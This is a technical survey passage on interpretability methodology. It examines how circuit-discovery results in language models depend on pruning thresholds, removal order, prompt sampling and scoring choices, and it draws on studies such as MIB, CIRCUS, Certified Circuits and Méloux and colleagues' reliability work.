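"Pruning sensitivity" refers to two tests. The main one checks whether a circuit changes when a researcher changes the pruning method used to find it, for example by raising the threshold or reversing the order of removal. A circuit that changes with the threshold partly reflects the researcher's choice of threshold. The other test checks whether explanations of a model's answers change when the researcher prunes the model itself, as developers do to reduce computing costs. If an explanation changes after someone removes a third of a model's attention layers, the change may only reflect the difference between the original and pruned models.

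### Sweeping the settings

The researcher picks a range of thresholds or size limits, ideally before seeing any results, and reruns the whole search at each one. For every setting, they record which components the circuit contains, how faithful it is, and how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate the circuit. They then repeat the sweep with different removal orders and tie-breaking rules. They hope to find a range of settings over which the circuit's components and scores both stay roughly the same.

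*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* swept ACDC's threshold on several Pythia models, for a task that had no reference circuit. Every run drew 256 training examples with the same random seed, so differences between thresholds didn't come from the data. The researchers discarded any threshold if another one gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence from the full model. The remaining thresholds form a Pareto frontier, along which smaller circuits have higher KL divergence. After some further filtering, a person chose one threshold for each model. One of the chosen circuits kept 32.9% of the model's connections, which is a lot for a circuit. The frontier doesn't determine which of the remaining thresholds is right, so readers need to see the whole sweep.

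Sometimes no range of cut-offs gives a stable score. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) pruned cross-layer transcoder features on IOI to fixed budgets per prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, their basic method's average faithfulness was 0.27 with 50 features, 0.34 with 100 and 0.43 with 200. The score was still rising at 200, the largest budget they consider practical for people to interpret, so any cut-off up to that point is arbitrary.

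Their work also shows what goes wrong at the cut-off. A method that ranks features one at a time discards features that do little alone but a lot together, like the inputs to an AND gate. Chen, He and Mesgarani measure this as synergy:

synergy = recovery from both features − recovery from the first − recovery from the second

When they promoted high-synergy features from just below the cut-off, faithfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.30 at 50 features but didn't change at 200. The gain is small compared with the standard deviation between prompts, which is about 0.16. They also found that most of the ranking methods converge at larger budgets, so comparing methods only at one large budget could hide a problem that matters for small circuits.

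Pruning tests need to record which components are in the circuit as well as its scores, because the components can change while the scores stay about the same. For example, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that the circuits found with 12 random seeds were almost constant in size and faithfulness, but typically had an overlap of only 0.5 to 0.7.

### When stability is built in

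Some procedures make circuits look stable across thresholds regardless of what the model does. The search in *LAWFUL* starts with an empty circuit and adds whichever component helps most, until the circuit keeps 30% of the original score. It then tries deleting the new components in eight random orders. It repeats this for targets of 40% to 90%, in steps of 10 points, starting each time from the previous circuit. It never reconsiders components from an earlier target, so each circuit contains the one before it. A component that enters at 30% will be in all seven circuits, even if later additions have made it unnecessary.

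The invented network shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the search breaks ties in favour of A1 over A2. Either would add 3 of the 4 points, so it picks A1, which is enough for every target from 30% to 70%. At 80% it adds B, and {A1, B} also meets the 90% target. A1 is therefore in all seven circuits and A2 is in none, although the two are identical. The eight deletion orders can't reveal this, because the search never adds A2. Running the search once more with the tie-breaking rule reversed would swap A1 and A2 and expose the problem.

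### MIB's area scores

Thresholds also cause trouble when researchers compare discovery methods, since a method can win just because its developers chose a favourable size. The MIB benchmark deals with this by scoring each method over many circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues define two scores, using the faithfulness ratio f that subtracts the empty circuit's score:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

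Here k is the proportion of the model's connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1, and Cₖ is the method's circuit of that size. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and join the points with straight lines.

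They use two scores because researchers want circuits for two purposes. CPR rewards a method for finding components that help with the task. CMD rewards it for matching the model, including the parts that work against the right answer. To see the difference, take the invented network with S, the component that subtracts a point, and leave out N. The full model scores 3. Two methods add the remaining components in different orders:

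| Order of adding | f with 1 component | f with 2 | f with 3 | f with 4 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B, A2, S | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| A1, S, B, A2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The method that adds S last scores better on CPR, because its circuits outperform the model over a wider range of sizes, but it scores worse on CMD than the method that adds S early.

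Nobody knows the best possible CPR or CMD for a real network, so the scores can only be used to compare methods. The formulas also give small circuits very little weight, because circuits with under 1% of the connections account for only a hundredth of the range of k, while those with more than half account for half of it. A method could therefore do badly on every circuit small enough for a person to understand and still get a respectable score.

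The area scores also ignore which parts a circuit contains, so they don't test whether a method keeps finding the same ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, object that benchmarks like MIB assume further compression will lead to one essential core. They searched GPT-2 for a second IOI circuit while penalising any connection used in the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance, yet each got every IOI answer right with all other connections set to zero. They also found an IOI circuit of just three connections. Whichever of the three they excluded, they could still find another good circuit.

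Removing either large circuit cut the model's accuracy to about 46%, so both matter in some way. But these results are a strong reason not to treat the smallest faithful circuit as *the* mechanism. They also show that threshold sweeps are limited, because a circuit can be stable across the whole sweep only because the method is biased towards it, while a different objective would find another circuit that works equally well.

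### Minimality

A completeness test can show that a researcher has pruned too much, while a minimality test checks for components that should have been pruned but weren't. In the version Wang and colleagues use, a component passes if removing it substantially changes the circuit's score after some set K of other components has been removed.

Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's class. Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference, but the size of the change varied widely. The largest change came from a duplicate-token head. With the other two duplicate-token heads already removed, removing it lowered the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the original logit difference. Two backup name movers barely passed the 1% threshold. With the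 name movers and negative name movers already removed, removing either backup lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

Those two heads would fail if the pass mark were 2%, so the minimality result also depends on where that mark is set. The published table has no error bars, so a change of 0.04 is hard to interpret.

The order of removal matters here too. Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers one after another, so each head's minimality score depended on its place in the sequence. Removing the last one raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, but the head still passed because the minimality score is an absolute value. The same rule lets the negative name movers pass, which makes sense because they push against the right answer, but it is odder for a head that is supposed to supply that answer.

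Passing therefore means only that a head has some effect in some damaged version of the circuit, not that the intact circuit needs it.

### Keeping what survives every setting

Instead of choosing one threshold, a researcher can prune at many and keep what survives. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs. The method builds one graph for a prompt, prunes it under several settings and gives each edge a stability score, which is the share of settings in which the edge survives. Parekh then sorts the edges into three groups:

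- Core edges survive every setting. Together they form the strict consensus.
- Contingent edges survive at least half of the settings but not all of them.
- Edges that survive fewer than half count as noise.

If each setting prunes harder than the last, the edges that survive all of them are the ones that survive the harshest, so taking the consensus adds nothing. Parekh avoids this by varying the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions. One setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges, and another keeps many nodes but fewer edges. Across nine such settings, the pruned graphs overlapped by only about a third on average, which shows how much an ordinary graph depends on the analyst's choice of setting.

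Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. The main finding is that the strict consensus retains a similar amount of influence to the union but is about 40 times smaller. The union keeps every edge that survived at least one setting. Influence retained is the total absolute weight of the kept edges divided by the total for the full graph. With nine settings, the consensus retained 81% on Gemma and 89% on Llama.

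The factor of 40 deserves some caution. The edge counts that match it (625 edges, or 2.5% of the union) come from an analysis with three nested settings, so the consensus is just the set of edges kept by the harshest setting. The ratio may therefore reflect the gap between a harsh and a loose threshold more than the benefit of consensus. Retained influence is also a weak test. On Gemma, the nine-setting consensus beat an equal number of randomly drawn edges on only 37 of the 50 prompts. Parekh describes retained influence as a structural measure and doesn't claim it is causal.

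The patching results are better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for other nodes of similar influence. Copying every node in the union gave 34.2. So the consensus nodes matter more than their influence alone would predict, but they leave out much of the effect. The link is weaker for individual edges, where the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

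The best single setting for each prompt did better than the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. Parekh points out that nobody could have picked that setting in advance. The stability scores also depend on the chosen family of settings.

Strict consensus could make the result worse for circuits with backups. The two circuits that the random-order search finds in the invented network share only B, so their consensus would recover just a quarter of the score. Researchers who use a consensus should also report the contingent edges, because alternative routes would appear there.

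### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A circuit can be small, easy to read and faithful by the usual score, and still describe a computation that pruning created. The clearest evidence concerns weight-sparse transformers, which researchers train with most of their weights fixed at zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. In the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

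Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. Their pruning method learns which nodes to keep by balancing task loss against circuit size, and it sets every other node to its average activation. It aims for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model of similar ability, and the one for closing strings had just 12 nodes and 9 edges. Performance was preserved when they ablated everything outside a circuit and dropped severely when they ablated the circuit itself, so they called the circuits necessary and sufficient.

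One researcher repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, which looked sensible. But four tests suggested that the circuits often didn't reflect what the models were doing.

In the simplest test, the researcher made up a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring.

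The researcher also compared the circuit's components before and after pruning. An attention head in the pronoun circuit attended strongly back to the name in the intact model, but equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond to names, so the head no longer had to attend mainly to the name. Someone reading the pruned circuit would have missed the step in which the intact model finds the name.

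Individual nodes also changed their meaning. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. Another responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterward. Ablation scores can fail to show such changes, because a node may be necessary in the original model and sufficient in the pruned one while having a different function in each.

The last test ran the pruned circuits on a kind of input not used during pruning. The task was a simplified version of IOI, with sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so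 it can't have relied mainly on the second strategy. The researcher pruned the model 100 times, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

A likely reason is that pruning can delete any combination of nodes, including one whose errors cancel, as when {A1} scored perfectly in the network with S. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output, also helps small circuits. If a few surviving nodes push weakly towards the right answer, the rescaling amplifies them. Freezing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It isn't a complete fix, because the circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

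These results don't refute Gao and colleagues' own circuits. The replication used different models and tasks, and it replaced deleted nodes with zeros because that gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that using averages instead would have been more faithful, with a size penalty of about 100 nodes on a simple pronoun task. The researcher was also questioning the pruning method, not weight-sparse training.

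Gao and colleagues' paper came before this critique, but one of its experiments addresses part of it. Their circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging a signal over all the previous words. If the unpruned model works the same way, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did fail on longer lists. This is good evidence for that particular circuit, because the prediction came from the pruned model and was tested on the unpruned one. Other pruned circuits need a similar test, along with a comparison of each node's activations before and after pruning.

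### Explaining a pruned model

Developers prune models to save memory and computing time, and they usually check only whether the models remain accurate. Two 2026 studies examined how pruning affects explanations of the models.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models with 32 or 36 layers, starting with the layers that changed their input least. On eight datasets, they estimated how much each word mattered with LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that perturb the input. After they removed one layer, Mistral 7B's most important words on a set of science questions were almost the same as before. The overlap fell as they removed more layers, and most of the other models and datasets showed the same pattern.

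They also measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when they remove the words that the explanation ranks highest. Pruning often lowered it, but erratically. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions at 82%, but the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 0.38 to 0.09. With four layers removed, it was 0.34. The explanations matched the words that human annotators had marked as relevant about as well as before, so a reader would have had no warning of the drop in comprehensiveness.

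In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues pruned image classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions, using four methods to remove up to 95% of the weights. They explained the classifiers' predictions with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make heat maps of the regions that matter to a prediction. They compared the top 20% of pixels in these maps before and after pruning, and separately measured how much masking the highlighted regions weakened the prediction.

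The two measures gave different results for GraSP, a pruning method that tries to preserve the flow of gradients. The maps differed from the original ones as soon as pruning began, but masking the regions they highlighted still weakened the predictions at almost every level of pruning, so the maps were still faithful to the pruned model.

An explanation of the original model may not hold for a model with different weights or fewer layers. If the pruned model relies on other words or regions, the explanations of both models can be right. In Khalid and colleagues' study, GraSP and a related method called SNIP included fine-tuning after pruning, while the other two methods did not, so some of the change seen with GraSP and SNIP may come from the extra training.

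Pruning can also make the explanation method itself fail. When Khalid and colleagues removed the 95% of weights with the smallest values, at least 99% of the gradients that Grad-CAM needs were close to zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the unpruned networks. Most of the activations remained, but the Grad-CAM maps became faint or diffuse. The language-model scores have a similar weakness because they are differences in confidence. Tropeano and colleagues note that pruning tends to make a model less confident, which by itself lowers comprehensiveness.

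Pruning the model can test an explanation only if the explanation predicts the result. Highlighting a word as important doesn't imply anything about which layers the model needs, so the explanation isn't refuted if the word is no longer highlighted after pruning. A circuit explanation does imply that removing layers outside the circuit should not change the behaviour. But checking this amounts to a faithfulness test with zero ablation, and a failure is just as hard to interpret. Anyone who deploys a pruned model should generate and test new explanations for it, regardless of the test results for the original model.

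## Testing reliability

Reliability is a property of the procedure that finds a circuit. To test it, researchers repeat the procedure with the same model and claim but change details that shouldn't matter, such as which sentences a generator produced. The claim about the IOI circuit covers a family of sentences, so running the procedure on a second batch from that family should identify the same heads. If it identifies different ones, the published list partly reflects the particular sentences in the first batch.

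### Repeating the search

1. Fix the model, the claim, the discovery method and its main settings, including the pruning threshold, which needs its own test.
2. Resample the prompts. If a generator exists, draw fresh prompts from it. Otherwise use the bootstrap, which draws from the original prompts with replacement until the new set is the same size, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
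3. Keep the prompts and change the random seeds, if the method uses any.
4. Reword the prompts without changing the task.
5. Vary incidental settings one at a time, such as whether the method combines scores across prompts by their mean or their median.
6. Compare the circuits' members, the scores of their components and their faithfulness.

Each repeat in a reliability test has to run the whole circuit search. Scoring one finished circuit on a hundred new batches shows how much its faithfulness varies, but not whether the search would find the same circuit again.

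Jaccard overlap treats every component as either in or out, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a large change. Rank correlation can, because it compares the scores that components received before the method applied a cut-off. If there are no ties, Spearman's version is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's ranks in the two runs. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

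Suppose a method scores six heads and keeps the top three:

| Head | Score in run 1 | Rank | Score in run 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 5 | 0.31 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.06 | 6 |

The two circuits share heads 1 and 2 but differ in the third, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.83. The scores barely moved, but three heads are almost tied at the cut-off. The researcher can be fairly confident about heads 1 and 2 and should report the third place as undecided. If ρ had been low as well, the scores would be unstable and changing the cut-off would not help.

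In a large network, most connections have scores near 0, and their order is close to random, so it helps to also compute ρ for only the connections that appear in at least one of the circuits. ACDC removes connections as it goes, so it doesn't give them all comparable scores. For methods like this, the share of runs in which each connection survives is a reasonable substitute.

For faithfulness, the researcher reports either the standard deviation across runs or the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. The CV makes the variability of different measures comparable, but it becomes very large when the mean is close to 0.

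### A steady score from changing circuits

Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of edge attribution patching (EAP) on the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The versions differ in how they estimate each connection's effect, how they combine the estimates and which replacement activations they use. The table compares each circuit with the median circuit of the seven, which has 28 connections. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. The counts of shared connections follow from the published sizes and overlaps.

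| Version | Circuit error | Connections | Shared with the median circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, averages | 0.19 | 28 | 28 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted activations | 0.20 | 16 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Gradients at two points only, sum, corrupted activations | 0.20 | 16 | 13 | 0.42 |
| EAP, sum, corrupted activations | 0.20 | 23 | 15 | 0.42 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, averages by position | 0.41 | 33 | 14 | 0.30 |
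| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted activations | 0.20 | 17 | 4 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted activations | 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 0.09 |

The circuit in the last row shares only three connections with the median circuit, out of 35 that appear in either. A researcher who looked only at the error would miss this difference and think the procedure was very stable, because six of the seven versions have an error of 0.19 or 0.20.

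The second row shows why the report should include circuit sizes. All 16 of that circuit's connections are in the median circuit, but the overlap is only 0.57 because the median circuit is larger, with 28 connections. For the same reason, the 10-connection circuit could not have scored above 10/28, or 0.36.

Scores can also be steady because every circuit fails in the same way. On IOI, the same seven versions found circuits of 3 to 12 connections, with errors from 0.69 to 0.82. The Greater-Than circuits have much lower errors, but it would help to know the error of an empty circuit, since its default answer might match the model's on many prompts.

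### How much the scores themselves vary

In their full study, revised in May 2026, Méloux and colleagues trace this instability to individual prompts. They study GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by patching it on each prompt and recording the change in output. They did this for IOI and Greater-Than, because exact measurement takes too much compute to use everywhere. The CV of a connection's effect was often about 0.5, so a connection with an average effect of 0.2 would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 across prompts. Because these measurements are exact, the variation comes from the model and the prompts. EAP, which estimates the effects from gradients, often had a CV above 1. Its estimates varied less in absolute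 terms, but their averages were smaller by an even larger factor.

An average can still be useful when results vary between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5 leaves an uncertainty of about 5% in the average, and a CV of 1 leaves about 10%. But many connections near the cut-off can have nearly equal averages, so a 5% change is enough to change which ones are kept. An average is also a poor summary if the connection matters for only one of two kinds of prompt.

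Méloux and colleagues then reran the search with EAP-IG, using 100 bootstrap samples, new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased prompts. These are the averages over models and tasks:

| What changed | Mean overlap | CV of overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.150 |

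Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than under sampling noise. The table supports this only weakly. Two bootstrap averages should differ about as much as two averages from fresh datasets of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows may come from another difference in the set-up. The paraphrase row also leaves out subject-verb agreement, a task on which the circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had errors of about 0.75, so that row's low average error isn't comparable with the others.

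They also created corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. It is debatable whether this tests reliability. Stronger noise removes more information, so the circuit may be changing because the experiment is measuring something different at each strength.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. They stress that the field would need to discuss any such threshold. Their circuit results cover only EAP and related methods. The overlap also counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly because its least important connections keep changing.

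### Different circuits from different inputs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) looked for such a core using a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training data. They built prompts from each band and from a mixture of all four, then ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

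Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, so someone comparing only the lists might conclude that models process rare and common words through different circuits.

The circuits' performance suggests otherwise. On average, they were only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. The gap was even smaller between repeat runs within a band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections in a band appeared in all three runs, yet a circuit did about as well on another run's prompts as on its own. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

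The averages hide one large asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The study attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. This explanation is plausible, but it means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

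Another result needs more caution. The researchers added each band's "band-specific" connections to the shared core, meaning the connections present in all five conditions. Accuracy rose almost as much on other bands (by 0.733 in Pythia-1.4B) as on the band itself (by 0.756). The paper defines band-specific connections as those found in one condition only. But in every model the gain on the band itself equals the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuit, which suggests that the test added everything outside the core. Many of those connections would be shared by several bands, which would explain why they helped on all of them.

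A positive control makes the main finding more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or looking up an answer memorised in training, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also worked on each other's prompts, whereas adding one rule's connections didn't help with the other rule. The same procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in a small model built to have them.

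The evidence for a single mechanism is good but incomplete. Most of the heads known to do this kind of copying were in the shared core. The researchers also swapped the residual stream between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. But this result is from the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the network, where the model may already have computed the answer. The swap therefore shows that the model stores answers from different bands in the same form, but not that it computes them in the same way.

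### Source-level and edge-level scores

The choice of test can hide how much circuits differ. ACDC selects individual connections, and an edge-level test keeps only those. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. If ACDC selects one of a head's 50 outgoing connections, the source-level test also keeps the other 49.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored the shared core, the connections found in all five conditions, at both source level and edge level. Source-level accuracy was 0.22 higher than edge-level accuracy in Pythia-70M and 0.85 higher in Pythia-1.4B (about 0.97 versus 0.12). The shared core appears to be almost the whole explanation when scored at source level, but at edge level it can barely do the task without the connections that vary between conditions.

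The source-level score is too lenient for a reliability test. It adds back the connections missing from each list, so several different lists can get nearly the same high score. If the claim names connections, the edge-level score is the right one to report. The size and direction of the difference between the two scores depend on the circuit, however. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they ablated connections instead of heads.

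### Scoring a circuit on another variant

Circuits from different prompts aren't always interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) changed the form of the task rather than the frequency of its words. It used 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in details such as whether an IOI sentence had two or three people, or whether the grammar was active or passive. In the entity-binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. Some variants changed which position in the list the question was about.

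The researchers found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then scored it on 200 test prompts from another variant. They compared its faithfulness there with that of the circuit found on that variant, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

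| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

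The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Every circuit also contained exactly 5% of the model's connections, so some may have failed on a harder variant because it required more.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine pairs transferred both ways on it, which agrees with the Pythia results. Changing which words appear in a copying prompt probably doesn't change the computation, but adding a third person to an IOI sentence may. A paraphrase is therefore a fair reliability test only if the claim covers both wordings. If the claim is about two-person sentences, failure on three-person sentences limits its scope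 but doesn't show that the search was unreliable.

### What low overlap can mean

Overlap alone wouldn't have revealed which pairs transferred. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the median was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. Low overlap has at least three possible causes, and telling them apart takes other tests:

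| Cause | Repeats on the same kind of prompt | Circuits scored on each other's prompts | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Overlap rises as the number of prompts grows | Usually similar scores | Drop the connections that rarely recur; the score should barely change |
| Redundancy | Overlap can stay low however many prompts there are | Similar scores | Ablate the parts that differ, separately and then together; the joint effect should be much larger |
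| Several mechanisms | High overlap within each kind of prompt, low between kinds | At least one circuit fails by more than the noise | Search each kind of prompt separately |

Noise and redundancy often occur together, because redundancy leaves the search with several equally good options and noise then affects which one it picks. In the Pythia study, most of the connections found in only one condition fell below the cut-off when ranked by a second method, with the cut-off set to give a circuit of the same size. These connections were marginal choices, but that doesn't show whether the model has parallel routes or just many connections that hardly matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Méloux and colleagues likewise separate instability, which more data might fix, from cases where several circuits would fit the evidence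 no matter how much data there was.

When results vary between runs because of noise, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends doing at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. This majority voting raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But it can be harmful when results vary because of redundancy, since it would discard two backups that each appear in 40% of runs.

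When prompts involve several mechanisms, searching for one circuit across all of them can hide the problem. The data-driven study mixed equal numbers of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the scores of the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined.

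The researchers tried to detect such mixtures by grouping prompts whose connections had similar scores. The grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method works best when the mechanisms are very different.

### A guarantee from random subsampling

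Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build a circuit whose membership comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt with a fixed probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies that a component is in the circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and that it is out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

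The guarantee covers edits to the set of prompts, where an edit means adding, deleting or replacing one prompt. Suppose two sets differ by r edits. If the random deletion happens to remove every edited prompt, the two sets leave the same subsample and the search gives the same result. This happens with probability pʳ, so a component's share of the vote can differ between the sets by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps a majority as long as:

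τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r, and rounding down, gives the formula for the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The default settings for image classifiers, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. A larger radius requires more deletion. With τ at 0.95, deleting 90% of the prompts gives a radius of 5, and deleting 99% gives 59. But this leaves very few prompts for the search, so a large radius is practical only with a large dataset. Because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

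The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than its formula supports. Under the theorem, the certified decision itself stays the same, which would require the component to clear 95% again. Suppose a search keeps a component unless one particular prompt is present. Without that prompt, the component gets every vote. With the prompt added, the component gets a vote only when the deletion removes the prompt, which happens 60% of the time. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would abstain. It is safer to conclude only that r edits can't turn a certified component's majority into a minority.

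In tests on GPT-2 small, certified circuits for IOI and Greater-Than got every answer right, as ordinary EAP-IG circuits did, but had 58% and 75% fewer connections, respectively. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion rate and τ for each task. For image classifiers, they repeated the search on unusual images, and the certified circuits tended to overlap more with the originals than ordinary circuits did.

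The accuracy figures for images are a poor measure of faithfulness. On a set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits were not reproducing what the classifier does. Each circuit was for one class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a different discovery method, ablation or model, or to rewording every prompt at once. It also doesn't cover completeness. If the search alternates between two backups and each appears in about half of the runs, the method abstains on both and leaves them out, as a strict consensus across pruning settings would. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

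### Repeatable mistakes

Repeating a search reveals only the errors that vary between runs. An error that affects every run in the same way leaves the overlap between their results high, and averaging more runs makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

One such error is a tendency to select components that matter for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks also overlapped heavily, and ablating one task's circuit damaged other tasks as much as its own. In circuits made of neurons, few neurons recurred across a task's examples, but ablating them did far more damage to that task than to any other. Choosing between the two kinds of circuit only by their consistency across examples would therefore favor the one less specific to the task.

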